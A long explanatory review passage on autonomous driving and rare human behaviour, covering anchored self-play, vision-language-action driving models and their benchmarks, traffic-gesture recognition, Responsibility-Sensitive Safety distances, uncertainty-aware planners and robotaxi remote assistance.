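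Suppose the anchor gives way at a junction 90% of the time and goes first 10% of the time. A learner that gives way half the time has a D of 0.37. D rises to 3.82 if the learner gives way only 1% of the time, but falls to 0.14 if it gives way 99% of the time. D therefore stays small when a learner follows a human convention more consistently than people do, but becomes large when the learner adopts the opposite convention.

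Diplodocus used the same kind of divergence but with the two policies in the opposite order, which ruled out any action that the anchor never took. Spiced self-play only penalises such actions, which is useful for driving because a short set of recordings may not include an emergency manoeuvre that the car will need.

The researchers tested the policies by log replay in 10,000 scenes held out from training. They compared the policies with versions of SMART, the imitation model, trained on different amounts of data.

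| Human driving data | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: left the road | SMART: at-fault collisions | SMART: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | – | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Full dataset (52 days) | – | – | 1.6% | 1.1% |

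A policy trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human driving data caused fewer than half as many collisions as SMART, which used 2,500 times as much human data. The anchor, trained on those 30 minutes alone, reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. The policy trained with it did so in 97%, so most of the skill must have come from self-play, which amounted to about 63 years of driving and took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

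The collisions also became less severe. The researchers measured severity by the change in the car's velocity on impact, a good guide to the risk of injury. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions involved a change of more than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), compared with 2.0% with an anchor. Since there were also far fewer collisions, severe ones fell from around 50 per 10,000 scenes to about one.

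However, cars left the road about twice as often with the anchor, so the share of scenes they completed without any failure barely changed, from 96.7% without human data to 96.8% with 30 minutes of it and 97.3% with three hours.

The method also used human data beyond the half-hour. The simulated traffic started from positions in up to 50,000 recorded scenes, and each road user's destination was where the real one had ended up. With a 30-minute anchor but only ten such scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. The method needs less recorded human driving, but it still needs a wide variety of real roads and traffic.

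### Manners or speed?

The anchored cars kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at junctions. They were also much slower, averaging 6.4 seconds per drive compared with 3.8 seconds for cars without an anchor. The unanchored cars were faster because reinforcement learning usually gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner, whereas few people try to finish every trip as fast as possible.

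Slower driving could explain much of the improvement in safety, especially in severity. Cornelisse and colleagues did not compare the anchor with a simple penalty for speeding, so it is unclear how much the policy learned about human conventions beyond driving more slowly.

The realism score rose from 0.680 without human data to 0.725 with 30 minutes of it, and more data did not raise it further. SMART scored 0.755 despite causing more collisions.

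The method's limits are clearer in busier traffic. In the 200 scenes where the recorded car's path crossed the paths of others most often, policies with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of scenes, compared with 4.9% for self-play without human data. The imitation model SMART caused collisions in 2.7%, so the advantage over imitation had disappeared, although the paper describes the margins as unchanged. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that their nine-second training scenes contain too little interaction.

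### Stronger anchors and new cities

A better model of human driving might do more to keep self-play humanlike. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a large model that observes the whole scene to guide a policy that observes only what is nearby. The policy had about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the large model, and ran about ten times as fast. Its realism score was 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the large model. For pedestrians and cyclists, the score rose from 0.648 to 0.729.

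This method is mainly useful for producing fast simulated traffic. It does not save much human data, because the large model learned from Waymo's full training set. But the quality of the anchor seemed to matter surprisingly little. An anchor with a realism score of 0.64 produced a policy that scored 0.73, which fits the finding that a half-hour anchor is good enough.

Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for each action in proportion to its log probability under the anchor. This worked less well than matching the anchor's full distribution of actions. If 60% of drivers wait at a junction and 40% go, the reward for probable actions favours always waiting, while matching the distribution preserves both choices. This matters for simulating unusual people, because rewarding typical behaviour tends to remove them.

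Self-play may also help a policy move to a new place. *SHRED* (2026) mentions NOMAD, a study of using self-play to transfer driving between maps. Cornelisse and colleagues cite an experiment in which anchored self-play adapted a policy to a new city, using the city's road layout and traffic positions but no recordings of people driving there. That would be a cheaper answer to the problem of Naples than collecting new human driving data, provided that the local conventions are visible in the map.

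*SHRED* trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, without human demonstrations. Unlike Gigaflow, it gives each type its own way of moving, rewards and destinations. This should at least allow a simulated pedestrian to move like a person rather than a small car.

### Replayed people and rule-following cars

None of these studies tested a policy with live people, whereas Carroll and colleagues did so in a soup-cooking game. They used programs or replayed recordings of people instead, and both substitutes have weaknesses that affect the case for self-play.

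Log replay favours policies that drive like the person in the recording. That person usually got through the scene without a collision, so a car in roughly the same place at the same time usually will too. The anchor cut the average distance between the policy and the recorded driver from 14.1 to 5.9 metres. Some of the fall in collisions would therefore have happened even if the policy had learned nothing about responding to others.

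The results with rule-driven traffic support this suspicion. On the 200 busy scenes, the policy trained by self-play without human data caused collisions in 3.8% of drives among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The rate was 2.8% with 30 minutes of human data, 3.6% with three hours, and 2.2% with 30 hours. The anchor probably helps, but its effect is smaller and less consistent than in log replay.

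Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some policies directly against replayed people. These policies had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2% to 0.3% in log replay, lower than any anchored policy, but 0.8% to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves. Replayed people never react, so training against them is apparently the best preparation for log replay but poor preparation for real traffic.

Rule-driven cars react, but they are too accommodating, and a policy can learn to exploit their habits. Chang and colleagues tested planners among their own simulated drivers and among those of the large imitation model. The results with their own drivers agreed less with results from log replay, which they interpret as a sign of greater realism. The lower agreement suggests that their drivers react more, but unrealistic reactions would also lower it.

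These tests are still useful for comparing policies and finding gross faults. Together they are good evidence that self-play can supply most driving skill, and that a little human data can correct some of the stranger habits it produces. They provide much less evidence about rare human behaviour, since the difficulty of the 200 hardest scenes comes from many crossing paths rather than from anyone behaving oddly.

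### Odd movements and unfamiliar signals

The half-hour anchor succeeds even though its recordings are very unlikely to contain a rare event. At an average of 40 km/h, half an hour of driving covers 20 kilometres, so the chance of meeting a once-in-a-million-kilometres event is one in 50,000. The recordings can therefore have taught the policy only common habits, such as how fast people drive and how much room they leave, and any skill it has in emergencies must come from self-play.

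Self-play could be enough for unusual movements. A car that has practised with millions of simulated blind, reckless and wrong-way drivers may handle a real one without having seen a recording of one. This is the best argument against Cohen's hypothesis, since the policy can get out of the way of a driver on the wrong side of the road without inferring why the driver is there. Whether this works on real roads is still a prediction, because Gigaflow's results come entirely from simulation.

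These policies' input does not include gestures such as a police officer's raised palm. Adding cameras would solve only part of this problem. TerraTransfer, another system that *SHRED* mentions, connects a self-play policy to a vision network already trained on images, producing a policy that drives from images without human demonstrations. Such a policy could in principle detect the palm, but without simulated officers it would still not learn to stop.

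## The view that unfamiliar situations call for general reasoning

New drivers can usually cope with a police officer directing traffic, even the first time, because they already know what police officers are, what a raised palm means, and why someone might be standing in the middle of a junction. They did not learn any of this from driving. Some researchers think learned driving policies lack this kind of knowledge, and that a model pretrained on text and images from the internet can supply it.

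*Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) presents the argument of Motional, a robotaxi company, that there are far too many unusual situations for engineers to devise a protocol for each. On this view, a driving model has to reason through situations it has never met, as a person would. If this is right, officers and sofas are hard for the same reason, and the same general knowledge should help with both.

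### From an image to a path

The main candidates for general reasoning are vision-language-action models, which start as general models of images and text and then learn to drive. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a reasoning network and a driving network, which makes the steps easy to follow. Suppose the car is waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are not working and an officer is waving its lane through.

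1. The reasoning network receives the front camera image, the car's recent speeds and headings, and a route instruction such as "go straight on".
2. It writes a description of the scene. Ideally this would be something like "Traffic lights off. Officer in junction, facing this car and beckoning. Cross traffic stopped."
3. It then writes a decision, such as "Pull away gently and go straight on, watching the officer." The researchers call this a meta-action.
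4. The driving network receives the image and the decision, but not the description. It produces points that give the car's position every quarter of a second, which set the speed, and points along the path every metre, which set the steering. If the car pulls away at 1 m/s², it should be half a metre along after one second and two metres along after two.
5. A conventional controller converts the points into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle repeats with a new image.

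Let o be what the car observes, ℓ the route instruction, c the description, m the decision and A the path. The two networks then draw their outputs from these probabilities:

(c, m) ~ π_reason(c, m | o, ℓ)

A ~ π_drive(A | o, m)

The officer's gesture can therefore affect the path only through the decision, or through whatever the driving network picks up from the image itself.

Other companies arrange the parts differently. Waymo's EMMA model, built on Google's Gemini, outputs the path directly as text, according to *Orion-Lite* (2026). The chipmaker NVIDIA trains reasoning and action together in Alpamayo-R1, specifically to handle rare situations. *CLAP* (2026) covers both systems and argues that all models of this type still perform much worse in rare situations because their training data contain so few of them.

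### Learning from explanations

Recordings don't include drivers' reasons, so developers have another model write the explanations. Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a rough label for each stretch of driving, along with the car's speed and heading over the next few seconds. Gemini expanded a label such as "the car is continuing straight" into "the car normally accelerates, then maintains speed while subtly drifting right". The two networks then learned to imitate the decisions and the paths.

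Gao and colleagues based the scene descriptions on the simulator's records of each road user's position and speed. Such descriptions would list the officer as a stationary pedestrian. If the trained model understands beckoning at all, that understanding must have survived from its earlier training on internet data.

Explanations could fix one weakness of plain imitation. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) point out in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* that if an officer beckons while the light is green, the recording doesn't show whether the driver obeyed the officer or the light. A written explanation would make this clear, but only if the model that wrote it guessed correctly.

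### Marks out of ten

The best-known test of these models on rare scenes is Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a set of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long. To show how rare such scenes are, the paper reports that automatic rules selected 6,888 miles from 6.39 million miles of driving logs, and that human reviewers kept about 30% of those. That leaves roughly 0.03% of the total. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a related competition, gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports the higher figure.) At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would cover about 5 kilometres of such scenes, taken together, each year.

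The clips fall into 11 categories, including cyclists losing control, animals, flooded roads and "uniformed pedestrians directing traffic". A policy receives camera images up to the moment the difficulty becomes visible, and plans the next five seconds.

To mark the plans, Waymo first generates up to 64 possible paths for each scene and narrows them to about a dozen. Trained raters choose three, including at least one good one, and mark each out of 10. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If r is the mark for a rated path, and e is the policy's distance from that path as a multiple of the permitted margin, the policy scores

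r × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

At 40 km/h or more, the margin after three seconds is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side. A policy that is then 5 metres behind a path marked 10 has an e of 1.25 and scores 5.6. The policy keeps its best score from the three paths, averaged over two times (three and five seconds ahead), with a minimum of 4. The final result is the mean over the 11 categories.

This scoring may be lenient towards a car that ignores the officer and stays where it is. If the raters included that path and marked it down only for needless braking and inefficiency, it would still score 8. Officers also have little effect on the overall mean. Even if a third of the construction scenes had an officer, and misreading the officer lowered each of those scores by four points, the mean would fall by only 0.12.

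The 2025 results show no clear advantage for models that reason in words:

| System | Reasons in words before planning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | no | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | no | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | no | 7.543 |

Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about reasoning than this table suggests. They suspect that written reasoning lets a model apply general lessons from one dataset to another, because adding driving data from other sources clearly helped Poutine and AutoVLA but hardly helped the two diffusion-based planners, UniPlan and DiffusionLTF. However, Poutine was also trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the raters' score, while AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. That difference alone might explain much of the gap between Poutine and AutoVLA.

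Scores have since risen slightly. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports the best published result, 8.135. It used NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 without retraining and adjusted how strongly the model's reasoning guided the path. DriveMA-4B comes next with 8.079. *NativeDrive* (2026), a system from November trained without reinforcement learning, scored 7.86, below Poutine's result from the year before.

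One objection is that other road users in a recorded scene do not respond to the plan. Xu and colleagues accept this limitation, saying that realistic simulation of camera images would take too many resources. Waymo replies more fully in the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), the later version of the paper. The researchers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted, then measured collisions, progress and departures from the road. The path with the highest rater score was also the best by these measurements 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest displacement error.

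That is good evidence that the raters' judgement is a better measure than distance from a recording. It is weaker evidence about dealing with people, because the other road users were simulated and the car could not change its plan in response to their reactions.

### Reasoning in training and on the road

Motional's dataset allows a more direct test of whether reasoning helps. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips, about 105 hours in all, from human driving that Kannan puts at 10,000 hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of candidate clips from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those that scored at least 5. A clip with an odd object or person qualified only if the driver had to respond to it, for example by braking or changing lanes.

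Each clip comes with three kinds of explanation, which AI models drafted and people checked. They cover where things are, why the driver acted as they did, and what would probably have happened if the driver had done something else. Huang and colleagues then trained several versions of a model called nuVLA on the same clips, with different explanations. They scored its five-second plans with the formula

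score = C × D × (0.3P + 0.2F + 0.5H)

where C stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying on the road, P for progress, F for comfort and H for similarity to the human driver. Multiplying by C and D means that a dangerous plan scores badly however smooth it is.

nuVLA's score rose from 64.98 out of 100 without explanations to 73.09 with all three kinds, mainly because it stayed on the road more reliably and drove more like the person in the recording. Its collision score rose only from 94.9 to 96.3.

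The model made these gains without writing out its reasoning while driving. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its reasoning before planning, which scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan. The comparable version that planned directly scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 24 metres in 1.7 seconds but less than 3 metres in 0.2 seconds.

So training on explanations helped, but reasoning through a situation before acting did not. This is some evidence against the idea that a car should reason through unfamiliar situations as a person does. But nuVLA's language model has only about two billion parameters, and a larger one might benefit more from such reasoning.

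SteerVLA is slower still, at 2.5 seconds per plan. The simulator needs a new plan 20 times per simulated second, so in effect it pauses until the model finishes. Gao and colleagues reply that they did not try to speed it up and that standard techniques would help. The delay also matters less in some rare interactions than in others. A 2.5-second delay in responding to an officer's wave will only annoy the drivers behind, but the same delay could be fatal when someone steps off the kerb.

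Written reasoning may also have little effect on what the car does. *Orion-Lite* notes that some models, including ORION and MindDrive, compute the path from the language model's internal state instead of from its text. Such a model could write "the officer is waving us through" and pull away only because the car in front did. SteerVLA avoids part of this problem because its driving network receives the written decision, but a correct decision doesn't guarantee a correct action. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, an earlier model called SimLingo produced a decision to slow down behind a blue car, then braked late and hit it.

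NVIDIA made Alpamayo-R1's actions more consistent with its reasoning by training it further with reinforcement learning. The record score on Waymo's test came from a different approach, which measures how much to trust the reasoning.

### How far general knowledge carries over

If general knowledge were enough, a model that had never trained on Motional's data should do well on it. Alpamayo 1.5 had no such training and scored 50.45, the lowest of the models Huang and colleagues compared, although an adjusted version of it leads Waymo's test. It avoided collisions about as well as most of the others but drove much less like the people in the recordings. The comparison is a little unfair, since the other models had trained on clips from the same cars and cities.

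General models also struggled with questions about the clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 55% of multiple-choice questions about driving decisions and 38% of those about alternative actions. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-4B, got 78% and 83% after training on the dataset. Even after training, no model could forecast movement over five seconds with an average error within a metre more than 0.2% of the time. Language models may therefore add some understanding of what people are doing and why, which coarse models of human behaviour lack, but they may be worse at predicting where people will be.

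Examples still matter a great deal. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to a fifth of the training clips, nuVLA's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. The smaller dataset may explain part of the fall, but either way the model needed many examples, as the rarity view predicts.

### Rare scenarios in a simulator

Gao and colleagues tested SteerVLA in CARLA, where other road users do react. Each route's score is the percentage completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and broken rules. Across 220 routes, SteerVLA averaged 90.7 and SimLingo 85.9. More than half of the gain came from separating reasoning from driving, and the rest from better explanations in training.

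The researchers also picked out 11 kinds of rare scenario, covering 80 routes. These are the most informative results:

| Scenario | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Traffic accident ahead | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Blocked junction | 5 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Yielding to an emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 5 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
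| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 10 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| All 11 scenarios | 80 | 83.9 | 91.9 |

The top three rows account for about 98% of the overall improvement. In those scenarios something blocks the way and the car has to work out how to proceed, often by finding a gap in other traffic. Where the difficulty was one person or vehicle doing something unexpected, SteerVLA did about as well as SimLingo. Each scenario had five or ten routes, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

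Another difficulty in interpreting the emergency-vehicle result is that SteerVLA has only a front camera, so it may not detect an ambulance approaching from behind, however much general knowledge it has about ambulances. The researchers cite this as a cause of failure and propose adding cameras. They also found that the model often failed to recover after a bad decision, such as changing lanes too early, so general knowledge did not solve the problem of drift in imitation learning.

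None of the 11 scenarios includes a person directing traffic.

### Reading a raised palm

Bossen and colleagues filmed an actor in front of a white wall, one or two metres from the camera, making eight traffic gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow". Three small open models classified the gestures and scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed gestures and false alarms. Human experts scored 0.70, which suggests that some gestures are ambiguous even to people when no road is visible.

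The models also made confident mistakes. In an informal trial on an image from real traffic, ChatGPT-4o reported that a girl was raising an arm to wave or point, when both her arms were at her sides. A car that acted on such a mistake might stop for no reason or, worse, take a random movement as permission to go.

Choosing the right response to a gesture may be harder than recognising it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined images of six hand gestures with eight written settings, including a busy road, a hospital ward and a building site. A model had to name the gesture and choose a response: stop at once, take more care, get help, carry on, or check with a person. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time overall, and 47.7% on the busy road. When the researchers told it the gesture in words, the overall figure rose only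 to 56.2%. Always choosing each gesture's most common correct response, whatever the setting, would have scored 62.5%.

These results call for some caution because Kim and colleagues used still images and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models may do much better. The answer key also reflects the opinions of a small group, and nobody measured how often other people would agree with it. The written settings didn't mention the person's role, so the models had no police uniform as a cue.

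Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Gesture Matters* (2026) uses the positions of a pedestrian's joints. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) argues for adding sound, since whistles, horns and sirens help to show what a gesture means. Training on labelled gestures would probably also help, given how much Qwen3.5-4B improved on driving questions, but ordinary recordings lack the examples it requires. *Gesture Matters* cites a finding that fewer than 2% of pedestrians make an explicit gesture before crossing, but also a virtual-reality study in which pedestrians gestured in 70% of encounters with driverless cars. Recordings of human drivers may therefore understate how often gestures matter.

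A model that cannot interpret a gesture could still be safe if it detected its failure and requested help from remote staff. In Kim and colleagues' test, checking with a person was the right response to 1,200 of the 4,800 items. GPT-4o gave this response 1,276 times, though often for the wrong items. Of the four open models, one gave it 16 times and the others never did.

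## The view that a car can be safe without predicting people well

A misread gesture is dangerous only if the car acts on it, so many engineers try to make bad forecasts harmless rather than improve them. The car keeps enough distance to stop, drives only where its makers expect it to cope, and asks a person when it is unsure. If this works, then even if Cohen is right that people are hard to model in rare situations, it would matter little for safety.

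### A following distance with a proof

The best-known set of rules for keeping enough distance is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted driverless cars to cause deaths at a thousandth of the rate human drivers do. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, which they considered infeasible. They didn't trust simulation either, because a new driving policy might confuse human drivers by doing something odd, and the simulator might not reproduce that confusion.

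RSS instead turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it more as a way of breaking safety into conditions that engineers can check than as a way of driving. A learned driving policy can therefore choose the car's actions while RSS limits them.

The simplest rule is for following another car. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes fairly gently to a stop. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision in this case:

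d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B))

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. The car behind accelerates at a rate of at most a during the response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s². The car behind covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second before it responds, then takes another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

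If the gap shrinks below this distance, the car must respond as assumed in the formula and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. A car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. When several cars are nearby, each one sets a limit on the car's acceleration, and the strictest limit applies.

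### What the formula assumes about drivers

According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS does not need to estimate what road users intend because it plans for the worst case. But someone has to decide how bad the worst case is. B is how hard the car in front is assumed to brake, and its value makes a large difference. The last column of this table assumes that all cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the safe distance.

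| Hardest braking expected in front | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| No limit | 65 m | 1,020 |

Suppose the car assumes that the driver in front will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and follows at 32 metres, but that driver brakes at 8 m/s². If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², as the rule allows, it will hit the other car at about 29 km/h. It could avoid the crash by braking harder, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

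Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that with no limit on B, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, which would then define what drivers are entitled to expect of one another. These expectations amount to a very coarse model of human behaviour. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states that the proof needs all traffic participants, not just the driverless car, to meet certain constraints.

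Rare behaviour can break those constraints. When two cars approach each other in one lane, the distance between them is safe under RSS if both can stop in time. This assumes that a driver on the wrong side of the road will brake. With both cars at 20 metres per second, and the earlier values for response, acceleration and gentle braking, the safe distance is 131 metres. If the wrong-way driver is drunk and keeps the same speed, the cars will meet in under four seconds unless the driverless car can swerve.

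RSS requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. If it can't, the wrong-way driver is responsible. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. Guaranteeing that it will never be in one is impossible, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. But a careful human driver who sees someone weaving half a kilometre away will often pull over long before any rule requires it.

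### Trusting the forecast less when it fails

RSS uses the same values of B and b whoever is driving the other car. A car could instead use an ordinary forecast and become more cautious when somebody stops behaving as forecast. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built a system of this kind for a small drone flying around a person on foot. Its human model assumes that the person is walking to a known goal, and gives each possible step u a probability proportional to

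exp(β × Q(u))

where Q(u) is higher for steps that lead to the goal more directly. If β is large, the person almost always takes the best step, and if β is zero, all steps are equally likely. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how far the drone should trust its model, and update it after every step:

new belief in β ∝ probability of the observed step given β × old belief in β

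Suppose a woman takes one-metre steps in any of four directions, and the drone's model places her goal 5 metres straight ahead. If Q(u) is minus the length of the route to the goal, β = 3 gives a 93% chance that she steps forward and a 3.4% chance that she steps left. With β = 0, each direction has a 25% chance. The drone starts with a 90% probability that β is 3. She then steps left to avoid some spilt coffee that isn't in the drone's model. The probability that β is 3 falls to 55%, and to 9% if she steps left again. After that second step, the forecast chance that her next step is forward is 31%, down from 86% at the start.

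The drone accepts only plans with at most a 1% chance of collision. As the forecast spreads out, more paths exceed that limit, so the drone takes a wider detour or waits. Between observations, the belief also drifts back towards an even spread, which gives old evidence less weight and lets confidence recover when the person becomes predictable again.

This method handles unusual movement elegantly, because the drone avoids the woman without having to work out why she turned. But it becomes cautious only after someone moves unexpectedly. The drone flew at up to 0.25 metres per second, so it could wait for that to happen, but a car at 50 km/h often can't when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A police officer who beckons from a junction wouldn't trigger the caution at all, because the officer doesn't move unexpectedly.

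### More caution where data are scarce

A car might do better with the pedestrian if it became cautious in unfamiliar situations before anything surprising happened. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, described a planner that does this:

1. Several models learn to predict how surrounding traffic will move, each from a different random sample of the same driving data.
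2. The planner proposes several policies, some bolder than others.
3. Each model imagines how each policy would turn out and gives it a score.
4. The planner judges each policy by its lowest score and picks the policy whose lowest score is best.

Suppose a car can either pass a stopped van or wait behind it. On a familiar street, three models might score passing at 9, 8 and 9, and all score waiting at 5. The lowest scores are 8 for passing and 5 for waiting, so the car passes. If a crowd has spilled into the road, the models have little relevant data and their scores for passing may vary more, such as 9, 4 and −10. Waiting still scores 5, so the car waits.

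In the CARLA simulator, the planner avoided potential collisions in rare cases without lowering its average speed in typical ones. Zhou and colleagues found it safer and more efficient than planners with a fixed level of caution, including one that was always conservative.

The method relies on the models' predictions differing in situations they have not learned to predict. If all the models learned from recordings in which people ignore hand signals, their predictions may match and all be wrong. Cohen's rule for asking a person has the same weakness. The planner also assumes that the car's actions do not affect how others move. This simplifies the calculation but rules out any plan that depends on somebody making room.

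### Choosing where to drive

Companies can also keep cars out of situations the cars handle badly. Each driverless service has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers intend it to drive, such as particular roads, speeds or weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of each company's domain, according to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026).

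Limiting a car's speed greatly reduces its need to predict people. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h hit a pedestrian who stepped out 15 metres ahead, because it needed 19 metres to stop. At 30 km/h, with the same half-second delay and the same braking, it needs only 8.5 metres and stops well short of her. The car avoids the collision without a better model of human behaviour, though journeys take longer.

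Limiting where and in what weather a car drives helps less with the dangers people create. A company can avoid a difficult junction or a forecast storm, but it cannot know which street a drunk driver will choose. As Zhou and colleagues point out, such limits cover only dangers that someone has already thought of or seen. Even a foreseen danger can be hard to avoid in time. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*.

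### What remote staff can and cannot do

When a car doesn't understand something inside its permitted area, it can ask for remote assistance. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can advise a lorry but cannot drive it. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave similar replies.

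In a typical session, as Motional described it, a car that finds unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends staff its view of the scene and a proposed plan. A member of staff approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blockage. The car carries out the suggestion only if its own sensors show that this is safe. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send someone to the car.

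Tesla replied that its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less and cannot exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, and reported that nobody had used it outside training.

Remote staff respond too slowly to prevent most crashes, such as when someone runs into the road. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a typical one-way connection delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. Staff also need seconds to look at the scene and answer, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres each second. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't design its requests for remote assistance to help avoid collisions. Remote assistance suits a stationary car facing an officer's ambiguous wave, where a person can supply the understanding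 that the driving policy lacks.

The car also has to detect when it needs help, and it can reject only some bad advice. It can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist, but if it asks remote staff whether it may pass a stopped vehicle and they answer wrongly, it may lack the information to overrule them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from remote staff.

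### How often cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles send requests for help. Waymo said only that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers.

Waymo's staffing sets a loose upper limit on how often remote staff can answer requests from its cars. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time, or about 11,760 staff hours a week, for 3,000 cars that drove 4 million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and staff worked without pause, they could answer 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate must be lower, perhaps far lower, since staff have quiet periods and other duties.

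Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, which it attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. This gives some support to Cohen's view that difficulties with objects are being solved faster than difficulties with people. However, the figures are shares, not rates, and Motional didn't say what makes up the other 94% in 2026. According to Markey's office, human supervisors also usually ride in Motional's cars, so its experience may differ from that of a driverless fleet.

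### When many cars ask at once

With one member of staff for every 43 cars, Waymo relies on its cars needing help at different times. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, independently of the others, staff receive 50 requests a minute on average and rarely more than 70. At 30 seconds per answer, the 70 staff for those cars can answer 140 requests a minute, so almost no car waits. But if something causes 1,000 cars to ask at once, the last one waits about seven minutes.

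Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes such a surge during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when cars asked staff to confirm that traffic lights were off and a backlog built up. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars had stopped and asked when unsure, as their designers intended. Some robotaxis also blocked others, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that such blockages are hard to clear if remote staff treat each car separately.

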